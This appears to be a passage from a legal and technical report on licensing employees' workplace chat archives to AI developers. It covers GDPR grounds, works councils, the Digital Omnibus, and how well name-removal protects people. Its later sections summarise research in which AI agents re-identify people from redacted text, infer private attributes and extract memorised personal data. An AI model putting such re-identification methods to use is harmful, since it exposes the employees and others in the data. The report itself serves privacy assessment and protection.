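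The EDPB kept this view in its 2020 guidelines on consent but allowed for exceptions. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming is over. Nobody is penalised for refusing, so the employees' consent can be valid.

The manufacturer could try to imitate this by asking each employee about her own messages and having an outside firm keep the answers from her managers. Section 26(2) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act treats consent as more likely to be free if the employee gains a legal or economic advantage, so giving her a share of the licence fee would count in the manufacturer's favour. But her consent would not cover her colleagues' replies, and if she withdrew it after training, it would be too late to keep her messages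 out of the training data.

The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on consent to license the whole archive, though consent might work for a small collection of threads in which every participant volunteered. It cannot rely on its employment contracts either, since it can employ and pay an engineer without selling her chats. The remaining ground is legitimate interests, which allows a use without consent if the use is necessary for a real interest and people's rights do not outweigh that interest.

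### The three-step test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the legitimate interests ground applies to AI. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three steps, all of which an organisation has to pass. It must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned.

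An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The Board lists developing a conversational assistant as a possible example, so the manufacturer's interest in building an agent for office work would probably qualify. Its wish to earn money can also be legitimate. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch tennis association that had disclosed its members' details to sponsors for payment, and accepted that a commercial interest can qualify if it is not contrary to the law.

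An employer would find necessity harder to show. The court suggested that the tennis association could have told its members beforehand and asked for their consent. An employer can't easily do the same, because its staff's consent is suspect, but it could use less personal data by exporting only the channels in which staff resolve technical faults. The developer could also train some of its agents in an invented company. According to the EDPB, using personal data is unnecessary if a model that involves none would serve the purpose.

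AI developers can argue that invented messages lack the noise of real work, but without a published test comparing the two, the manufacturer would struggle to justify handing over all five years. It has a better case for sharing a limited set of threads. Lawyers may disagree about how closely a substitute must match real messages to count as equally effective.

The last step, the balancing test, depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Under recital 47, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, the expectations that count are those people had when the organisation collected their data. Someone who wrote a message in 2021 could hardly have foreseen its sale to an AI developer. The manufacturer could add AI training to its privacy notice now, but the EDPB warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect it.

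The EDPB also lists safeguards that can shift the balance in the manufacturer's favour. The manufacturer could let anyone opt out without giving a reason, wait some months between the notice and the training, and replace real names and email addresses with false ones. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count. Breaking the links between an engineer's messages would protect her better than false names would, but a developer that needs to follow her through a whole repair might object.

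If the manufacturer offered the entire archive, the balance would almost certainly favour the staff. It would have a plausible case if it offered only fault-repair threads from open channels, excluded direct messages and gave staff an unconditional opt-out. No court seems to have ruled on either offer, and lawyers disagree about the narrower one because even technical threads record years of an employee's behaviour.

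### From public web pages to private messages

The EDPB's July 2026 guidelines are its most detailed account of this test for training data, but they concern web pages. They expressly exclude an organisation's own data and brokers that only hold datasets for others, though the EDPB notes that data protection law still applies to them. The guidelines do cover developers who acquire scraped datasets from a broker, according to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). A chat archive is not scraped, so a developer who acquired one from a broker could apply the guidelines only by analogy. The guidelines are also still a draft, on which the EDPB accepted comments until 30 October.

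| Reasoning about web pages | Does it carry over to the manufacturer's chat? |
|---|---|
| People who make a post visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to reuse it | No: the writers were addressing colleagues or a business partner |
| A developer can limit the harm by leaving out material that is only visible after logging in | It points against the deal, because the whole archive is behind a login |
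| A developer should consider synthetic data and filter out what it does not need | Yes, and an employer can sort its own channels more easily than a scraper can sort the internet |
| Mass collection may make people censor themselves | Yes, and more strongly, because staff cannot do their jobs without the chat |
| Public notice can replace individual notice if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort | Seldom, because the employer has most people's addresses |

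The guidelines give an example in which a developer may generally meet the test. The developer uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public, respects copyright, guards against memorisation and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. The manufacturer could adopt all of these safeguards and still not fit the example, because the people who wrote its text had not chosen to publish it.

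In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request for an order stopping Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's users could object or make their posts private, which weighed in the company's favour. The pump manufacturer's staff had no comparable setting, and an administrator could export their messages even though they were already private.

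### A new purpose and sensitive remarks

Even with a legal ground, the manufacturer must comply with the principle of purpose limitation. It collected the chat messages so that people could make and repair pumps. Unless it has consent or a specific law allows it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lets it use the messages for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. To decide whether it is, the manufacturer must consider the link between the purposes, the context and relationship in which it collected the data, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards.

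Most of these factors count against the licence. Training an outside company's agents has little connection with repairing pumps, the employees depend on the manufacturer, and the agents might eventually do some of their work. Replacing names with codes helps somewhat. On balance, licensing the whole archive probably fails this test too, and a strong legitimate interest would not change that. The EDPB did not analyse compatibility in its opinion but told regulators to assess whether it applies.

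A developer might argue that its training is scientific research, because the GDPR generally treats research with suitable safeguards as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. Lawyers disagree about how far commercial development counts as research. The term fits a university studying how engineers diagnose faults better than a company preparing a product for sale. Section 24 of the German data protection act allows private organisations to use data for some new purposes, such as pursuing legal claims, but not to sell it for training.

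The remark about the fitter's depression also falls under Article 9, which bans the use of information about health, trade union membership, religion and several other subjects unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The EDPB quotes a Court of Justice ruling that if an organisation collects ordinary and sensitive data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item can bring the entire set within the ban. Five years of conversation among 300 people will contain many such items.

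The EDPB's scraping guidelines leave a narrow way around the ban on processing sensitive data. They draw on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling that the ban applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning may help a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally while scraping, if its activity resembles a search engine's, it could not readily have identified the data beforehand and it takes effective precautions. The developer would have to filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any it later found and prevent the model from revealing any that remained.

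The manufacturer is unlikely to qualify for that exception because, unlike a scraper, it knows what its channels are for and can search them before anyone trains on them. It would have to find and remove the health remarks first, and probably leave out the works council's channel. Lawyers disagree about what happens if it searches carefully for health remarks and still misses some of them. The Cologne court held that the ban applied to sensitive details about third parties in public posts only once the person concerned asked for their removal. Another court might refuse to extend that ruling to a private archive.

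### Notice, objection and transfer

Article 13 of the GDPR requires the manufacturer to tell the people it collected the messages from before using them for the new purpose. Under Article 14, the developer normally has a month to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else. It doesn't have to notify them individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information and take other steps to protect them.

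One example in the scraping guidelines closely resembles the manufacturer's plan. A developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, whose full names and email addresses appear in the data. The EDPB concludes that the developer should inform each of them. The pump archive involves 1,650 people. Because its messages go back five years, some addresses will no longer work. A public notice may be enough for those people, but everyone else should be notified individually.

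If the developer receives only codes instead of names, it may be unable to contact anyone. The manufacturer could solve this by sending both companies' notices before it delivers the data. Even if it replaces names with codes, the manufacturer may still have to tell people who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this duty must be judged from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection, whether or not the recipient can later identify anyone.

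Article 21 also lets people object, for reasons connected with their own situation, to a use of their data based on legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop that use unless it shows compelling grounds that override theirs. The fitter has an obvious reason to object, and if his objection succeeds, he can also ask the manufacturer to erase the data under Article 17. The manufacturer must normally tell the developer about the erasure.

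These rights work only if people can use them before training. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has been trained on a person's data. The EDPB accepts that nobody can easily delete personal data from a model with present techniques. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes that admission but criticises the Board for not always adjusting its requirements to match. The practical answer for the manufacturer is to announce the plan several months early, remove the messages of those who object and only then export the rest.

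Sending the archive to the United States requires a further safeguard. The simplest option is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which certified American companies promise to follow European-style rules. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A developer outside the scheme can sign the European Commission's standard contract clauses, but the manufacturer must then assess whether American law would undermine them. The licence can probably pass that assessment. Even if the transfer is lawful, the sale itself still needs a legal ground.

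### *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects workplace messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007 and then asked whether he had used the account privately. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and conversations with his brother, and then dismissed him.

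The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that they had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The Romanian courts had not checked whether the company warned him beforehand that it might read the content of his messages. The Grand Chamber told national courts to consider:

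- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring before it began;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- what reasons it had, with stronger ones needed for reading content than for recording who wrote to whom;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the employer reading content without warning.

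The case concerned monitoring for disciplinary purposes, so it does not directly decide whether an employer may license an archive. But a court that applied these factors to the pump manufacturer would find five years of content instead of a week's, an unknown number of readers, and a commercial reason instead of a suspected breach of the rules. The manufacturer's best argument is that nobody would lose a job over what a particular message said. Unlike the dismissed manager in the American case *Smyth v. Pillsbury*, Bărbulescu kept some protection for what he wrote on a work account, even though his employer had banned private use.

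### National employment rules and works councils

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states make more specific rules for employees' data, and lets employers and staff representatives do so through collective agreements. In C-34/21 (2023), a staff committee representing teachers in the German state of Hesse challenged the live streaming of lessons without the teachers' consent. The state relied on its own employment data law. The Court of Justice held that a national rule under Article 88 cannot simply repeat the GDPR and must contain specific protections for employees' dignity, interests and rights. Courts must disregard a rule that fails these requirements, unless it meets the GDPR's conditions for another kind of national law.

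Section 26(1) of Germany's federal act has almost the same wording as the Hesse rule, so most lawyers now think private employers should rely on the GDPR's general grounds instead. Section 26(1) was never much use to the pump manufacturer, because it covered only data processing necessary for employment, which does not include selling chats.

If the manufacturer's licence is otherwise unlawful, approval by its works council, a body elected by the staff, cannot make it lawful. In C-65/23 (2024), a German company had tested Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, with employees' data. Its works agreement allowed it to transfer certain details, such as names and work telephone numbers, but it also transferred salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. The court ruled that a collective agreement must meet the GDPR's main requirements, including necessity and the ban on using sensitive data, and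 that judges can fully review whether it does.

The council can still block or reshape the plan. Section 87(1)(6) of the Works Constitution Act gives it a say over introducing and using technical systems intended to monitor staff's behaviour or performance, and German courts apply this to systems that are merely capable of such monitoring. A chat platform that records who wrote what, and when, normally qualifies. The employer cannot go ahead without either the council's agreement or a binding decision from a conciliation board with an outside chair.

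It is less clear whether a one-off export to an outside developer counts as using such a system. The manufacturer could argue that the developer has no interest in judging the staff. The council could reply that searching, linking and coding five years of messages shows how each person works. In practice, the existing works agreement on the chat platform may settle the question, because many such agreements limit what the employer may do with the data. The council also has a general right to information. Since 2021, the law has presumed that the council needs an expert, paid for by the employer, when it has to assess the introduction or use of AI.

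These powers do not protect everyone in the archive. The council represents current staff, so the 1,200 outsiders have no vote, and most former employees will never hear of the negotiations. Many German companies of this size also have no works council, because the law lets staff elect one but does not require it.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One new article would state expressly that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the article and moved its substance to an explanatory recital. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the law firm Noerr, called this the wrong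 signal because an express rule would reduce uncertainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that the Council was leaving more of the law for regulators to interpret.

The Council restored the article, now numbered 88bis, in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The article is not yet law. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations will follow. In early October, the Parliament's political groups were still far from agreement (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). A separate part of the Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, took effect in July.

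The Council's text would keep the balancing test because Article 88bis refers back to the existing legal ground (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). It would also require safeguards and a right to object for all AI uses. Sensitive data could remain in training material only as an incidental residue. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

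The privacy group noyb expects far worse. In its *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen's reading suggests. But the worry has some basis, since a court may give AI development more weight if the law names it. ztfr.eu, writing before the October agreement, expected the Commission's version to clarify the law without transforming it, because most people still do not expect anyone to train AI on their data.

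The group wrote that Germany supported the change, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against the Council's position with Austria and Estonia. They could both be partly right. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany may have opposed the package while accepting its AI clause.

For the pump manufacturer, Article 88bis would help most with the choice of legal ground. It is less clear whether a company that only sells its chats would count as developing AI, and the reported text does not remove the separate test of whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The developer could gain more from a new Article 25a, under which coded data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people in them. White (2026) notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating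 stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council otherwise kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. Whether a developer could identify people from the text of their messages is a question of anonymity, which the EDPB covers in separate guidelines, 02/2026.

The package could also make a sale harder to discover. The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to personal data, and an access request is the main way a former employee can find out who received her messages. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

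### How British law differs

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a British manufacturer would face mostly the same tests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some of them.

| Subject | British rule under the 2025 act | Effect on a licence for workplace chat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Organisations can skip the balancing test for listed interests, such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people | None, because AI training is not listed |
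| New purposes | Some purposes automatically count as compatible, including public security, taxation and legal duties | None, for the same reason |
| Research | Commercial work can qualify if someone can reasonably describe it as scientific | A developer has a somewhat better argument than in the EU, but product training may still fail |
| Access requests | An organisation need make only a reasonable and proportionate search | A former employee may not learn of every message that mentions her |
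| Transfers abroad | Protection in the other country must not be materially lower than in Britain | Possibly easier, depending on how regulators apply the test |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It advises employers to define their purpose, choose the least intrusive method, tell workers clearly what they collect, and assess the risks before any monitoring that is likely to threaten people's rights. Like the European regulators, the ICO considers consent usually inappropriate because employers have power over workers. Its guidance covers contractors and gig workers as well as employees. Although the guidance was written for monitoring, an employer that needs a clear and proportionate reason to read messages should need at least as strong a reason to sell them.

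The ICO has been more open to licensing by publishers. In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, it mentioned a possible alternative to scraping, in which publishers collect personal data directly from people and license the data transparently. An employer could cite this in favour of selling its archive. The comparison depends on the employer being transparent too, though, and a publisher's contributors, unlike employees, know they are writing for publication.

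Britain has no general equivalent of the German works council's veto. Employers may have to consult recognised unions or staff representatives on some subjects, but employees are more likely to depend on their individual rights. Employers must also respect confidentiality, and British courts must take *Bărbulescu* into account under the Human Rights Act 1998.

### Enforcement so far

No European or British regulator appears to have punished an employer for selling staff messages to an AI developer, but several have acted over similar material. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers at its Nuremberg service centre had recorded details of employees' illnesses, families and religious beliefs, often after informal conversations. Staff discovered the files when a configuration error made them accessible to the whole company for a few hours. In December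 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring employees excessively, including by taking regular screenshots of their computers.

The AI developer takes a risk as well. The European Data Protection Board says that when a company deploys a model that another company trained unlawfully, and the model still contains personal data, regulators should consider whether the deployer checked where the data came from. A developer's business customers may therefore ask for evidence that an archive was obtained lawfully. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The developer could still be penalized for the training itself.

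Workers can claim compensation, but the sums may be small. When the Workday case returned to Germany's Federal Labour Court in May 2025, the judges awarded the employee €200 for losing control of his data. If all 1,650 people in the pump manufacturer's archive won the same amount, the total would be €330,000, but a court would assess each claim separately, and most people would never bring one.

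## Whether removing names protects the people in the messages

Firms that trade in message archives answer most privacy objections by saying that personal details are removed before an AI developer trains on the text. If removal worked perfectly, a developer could learn how a billing company fixed its invoices without learning which employee had a bad back. In practice, software misses some names, and a person's job, workplace and dates can identify someone whose name has been removed.

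### How a firm cleans an archive

Suppose a broker hires a firm to remove personal details from the billing company's chat. The firm's software first looks for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. Names have no fixed format, so either a second program predicts from context which words are names, or a large language model marks them. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of four such designs, explains that format rules are fast and predictable but cannot detect a name they were not given in advance. The billing company can help by supplying its staff directory, though the directory will not list the bookkeeper or anyone's nickname.

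The software then replaces each detail with a label. The engineer becomes PERSON_2 wherever she appears, so a reader can still tell that the same person suspected the rounding code and fixed it. Some firms insert invented names instead. If the software misses a real name, a reader then has trouble telling it from the invented ones.

Sensitive passages are harder to find. Software has to recognise that "his back's gone again" concerns someone's health, although the phrase contains no name, number or medical term.

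Finally, reviewers read a sample of the cleaned messages. If they read 3,000 and find no personal details, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one message in 1,000 still contains any. In an archive of 100 million messages, up to about 100,000 could still contain personal details.

### What the software misses

An American tutoring platform ran 1,000 chat sessions through Presidio, a widely used free Microsoft tool for removing personal details, before sharing them with researchers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) checked the result using a language model with hand-refined instructions. They found personal details still in 201 of the 115,620 messages, including 159 names. Their examples show that Presidio can catch "hey Olivia" but miss "hey olivia", which matters in office chat because many people don't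 use capitals.

At that rate, about 0.17 per cent, roughly 174,000 of 100 million messages would still contain a personal detail. The rate could easily be higher for work email, because most emails name somebody. If 100 million emails each contained one name and the software missed 5 per cent of the names, 5 million emails would still show a name.

Other recent tests measured the share of personal details that detectors miss. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Zafar and Nowaczyk wrote 560 informal examples with typing errors, abbreviations and missing punctuation. *REDACT* (2026) graded details by sensitivity, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) used scanned documents, which resemble the attachments in an email archive.

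| Test | Text | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Tutoring chat with invented details in place of the real ones | Presidio: 22–25% of all details; six language models with basic instructions: 23–42% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk | Informal synthetic messages | Presidio: 5% of names and 54% of places; a small language model: 22% of names and 53% of places |
| *REDACT* | Highly sensitive details in several languages | Presidio: 93%; GPT-4.1: 26%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 23% |
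| *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* | Scanned documents containing social security numbers | Presidio: 3% of documents; Google: 7%; Amazon: 23%; Microsoft Azure: 30% |

None of these tests used a company's chat archive, and newer language models may do better. A careful firm would also combine several detectors, because they make different mistakes. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio found every social security number, while the small language model mislabeled many card numbers. But even the better language models missed about a quarter of the highly sensitive details in *REDACT*, and the remark about the colleague's back is that kind of detail.

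Software also removes too much. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly 65 per cent of the messages the tutoring platform had altered were missing text that was not personal, such as long decimals that looked like driving licence numbers. In the billing archive, the same error could delete the corrected invoice totals, leaving a practice task built from the thread with no right answer. A buyer who needs usable records therefore has a reason to prefer lighter cleaning.

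### What the legal standards require

California's privacy act, the federal health privacy rule at 45 C.F.R. 164.514 and the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* set different tests for whether data still identifies people. The health rule offers two methods for de-identifying data. It binds mainly healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but other organisations often use its methods. The EDPB's guidelines are a consultation draft from July 2026.

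| Standard | Test | Role of promises and security |
|---|---|---|
| California's definition of de-identified data | Nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular person or use them to infer information about that person | The holder must take reasonable precautions, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients by contract |
| US health rule, list method | The holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and does not know of a way to identify someone from the rest | None required |
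| US health rule, expert method | A qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small | The expert can take the recipient's circumstances into account |
| EDPB guidelines | The likelihood of identifying any of the people is insignificant in practice | They can support technical measures but do not make data anonymous by themselves |

The list method removes specific kinds of identifiers, including names, places smaller than a state and dates more exact than a year. It is the easiest method to check because an auditor can look for each kind in turn. But it was designed for medical records, and a chat message can also identify someone through a running joke or a well-known mistake, which no simple list would cover.

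The EDPB asks whether data pass three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the records to other information about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person, beyond what they could have learned from general knowledge.

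The law firm Freshfields illustrates record isolation with an office where many people work in finance and many leave after 8 p.m., but only one person does both. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, but failing any of them calls for further analysis, because a record can be unique without anyone being able to tell whose it is.

Under its guidelines, the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, which is especially hard to achieve for large archives. If some people remain identifiable and the holder does not handle their records separately, European data protection law covers the whole dataset. Given the miss rates above, an archive of 100 million emails is very unlikely to qualify as anonymous after automated cleaning alone.

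### *EDPS v SRB* and coded data

A seller might argue that messages with codes in place of names are anonymous for the buyer as long as the seller doesn't share the list matching codes to names. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name, but did not share the list matching codes to names.

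The court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people, but still personal for the organisation that holds the key.

The ruling helps the German pump manufacturer's buyer only a little. The buyer would not have the key, but it would have five years of conversation and access to the internet. The EDPB counts searching the web and hiring someone with the necessary skills as means of identification. If the buyer is reasonably likely to pass the messages to another company that could identify the writers, the messages are personal data for that transfer too.

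### Why linked records are valuable and risky

Spirit's agreement with Google required the firm cleaning the data to preserve referential integrity, the links between records that a developer needs to follow a job from complaint to repair. The Next Web explains that a person therefore keeps the same coded identity across an email, a support ticket and a code change.

The same links gather everything about one person in one place. Spirit's archive included 372,585 code changes with author information and timestamps, according to PPC Land. Suppose one of its programmers had published a distinctive piece of that code under her own name. Anyone who matched the two copies would learn her code name in the archive and could then read every message filed under it.

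Ordinary facts can do the same, as an invented airline shows. It has 5,000 crew, spread evenly over 10 bases, 15 joining years and 50 possible weeks of annual leave:

5,000 ÷ 10 bases = 500 people at each base

500 ÷ 15 joining years ≈ 33 people at each base who joined in the same year

33 ÷ 50 leave weeks ≈ 0.67 people for each combination

Base, joining year and holiday form 7,500 possible combinations for 5,000 crew. If the crew were distributed among them at random, about 51 per cent would have a combination that nobody else shared. A former colleague who remembered these three facts about a flight attendant could therefore find her code about half the time. A stranger might learn her base and joining year from her LinkedIn profile and the holiday from her photographs.

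Real crews are spread unevenly across bases and leave dates. Someone at a large base who takes leave in August is harder to identify than someone at a small base who takes it in February. The average risk can therefore look low even when a few people are very easy to identify.

Less precise data would protect the crew better. If the archive showed only the season of each person's leave, the average group would grow from less than one person to about eight. The health rule's list method would remove the base and the week, leaving groups of about 333 people. But an agent learning to schedule crews needs data on where people are and when they are away, so these changes could make the records unsuitable for that task.

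A firm that cleans the data could also give each person a new code for every job. PERSON_2 would refer to one engineer throughout ticket 4127 and to someone else in the next ticket. Anyone who recognised the engineer in one thread could not then use her code to find ten years of her messages. A developer building practice tasks would keep most of what it needs, but one studying how an employee's work changed over time would lose more.

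### Identifying people from text

Until recently, identifying who wrote a set of messages with the names removed meant reading them and searching for clues by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

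In a second experiment, researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, their system found 45.1 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical technique. An attacker could use a similar method on a company's archive by compiling a list of former staff from LinkedIn and comparing each profile with the coded records. In the experiment, matching was easier with a smaller list.

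Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high, because the participants had publicly linked their accounts and so probably revealed more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. But the system did much better when it had more text. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, it identified 3.1 per cent of those whose two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. Ten years of someone's work chat would contain far more clues than posts about a few films.

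Researchers have also tested real interviews that Anthropic published after redacting them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists, although they could not confirm every match. Scientists who describe their published research are unusually easy to identify. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other jobs, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

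Wen and Li then had a language model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they could check the agents' answers. The strongest AI agents identified about 48 per cent of the subjects. The researchers also used Presidio to mask the names in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one agent had identified. The agents' average success rate fell from 75.1 to 62.0 per cent, and at least one agent still identified the subject in 85.3 per cent of these interviews. This shows that removing names does little to protect someone whose work history is distinctive, although the 85.3 per cent figure is not the risk for an average employee, because the researchers chose interviews that an agent had already solved.

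Wen and Li had better results when they replaced identifying details with plausible false ones. The agents' average success rate fell to 34.2 per cent, and no agent could identify the subject in 44 of the 143 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) takes a related approach, using an attacking agent to find the revealing details before rewriting the text. For a practice task, rewriting is safe only if it keeps the facts the task depends on, so it could change an engineer's home town but not the faulty line of code.

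Some evidence is more reassuring. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a model recovered none of the real details from 100 messages that had invented ones in their place. But the model had to reverse the substitution, which is harder than using a search engine and the rest of the text to identify the writer.

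Wrong guesses can hurt people too. If an agent attributes the joke about sick leave to the wrong manager, that manager may have to answer for something she never wrote. When the agents in *AgentDoxx* answered wrongly even though the right name was in their search results, they usually named another specific person.

### Inferring private facts and recognising style

A reader may learn something private about a person whose name has been replaced with a code before finding out who they are. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy, according to its developers. In the billing archive, an agent could infer back trouble from requests for a different chair and a series of morning appointments, even if the cleaning firm had deleted every direct mention of illness.

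These inferences also make identification easier. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still reveals a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. Very few people match all four details, even though many match any one of them.

Writing style is another clue to identity that remains after names are removed. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model on each of eight authors' books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. Recognising one of eight authors from whole books is much easier than recognising one of 80,000 account holders from short chat messages, so the result is weak evidence about an archive of Spirit's size.

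Computer code may be more revealing than email. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that used one sample of each person's code and picked the right programmer from among hundreds about two-thirds of the time. A software engineer who has published code online may therefore be easier to recognise than the manager who emailed her. Giving her a new pseudonym for every ticket would not prevent this, because her coding style would stay the same.

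### Text that a trained model has memorised

All these attacks require a copy of the archive, so only the buyer, its staff, later recipients and thieves can carry them out. But anyone who can use a trained model can try to extract personal details from it. *RedacBench* (2026) distinguishes this risk from inference and cites work published in 2025 by Nasr and co-authors, in which a model reproduced memorised personal details when given targeted queries.

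*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) estimates that the Pile, a public collection of training text, contains about 12.6 million genuine email addresses. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, and email archives contain a lot of repeated text because each reply tends to quote the messages before it. If name-removal software misses a name in the first email of a long thread, it may miss the same name 20 times. Removing duplicates before training would reduce this risk.

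Models also retain facts about people even when they don't repeat a passage word for word. In Wen and Li's experiment, three models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the 822 subjects without web search, using only what they had learned in training. The subjects had a public presence, so the training data may have mentioned them many times. A model would normally learn much less about an employee who appears only in one company's archive.

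Removing names probably protects people better when someone extracts memorised text from a model than when someone attacks the archive itself. If a model repeats that PERSON_4 has a bad back, a stranger can't tell who that is, but someone with the archive could search everything else PERSON_4 wrote for clues to who he is. The protection against extraction fails if the cleaning software missed his name, because the model could then repeat the name along with the detail about his back.

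### What contracts and outside review add

Buyers and sellers can reply that laboratory attacks exaggerate the danger, because the people who hold an archive have promised not to identify anyone and have little reason to try. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, express the overall risk as

R = P(A) × P(D|A)

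where P(A) is the probability that someone attacks the data and P(D|A) is the probability that the attack succeeds. Cleaning lowers the second number and security lowers the first. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker would have a 10 per cent chance of identifying a given flight attendant. If the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, her risk is 2 per cent. If security reduces the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, her risk falls to 0.1 per cent, although the archive itself is unchanged.

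*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 review, describes British secure data environments, which hold de-identified patient records for health researchers under additional safeguards. An AI developer could likewise keep an archive on isolated computers, record who opens it and forbid copies. Google accepted a secure environment and an independent assessor for Spirit's data. An assessor can also pay a team to try to identify people in the data before the buyer receives it.

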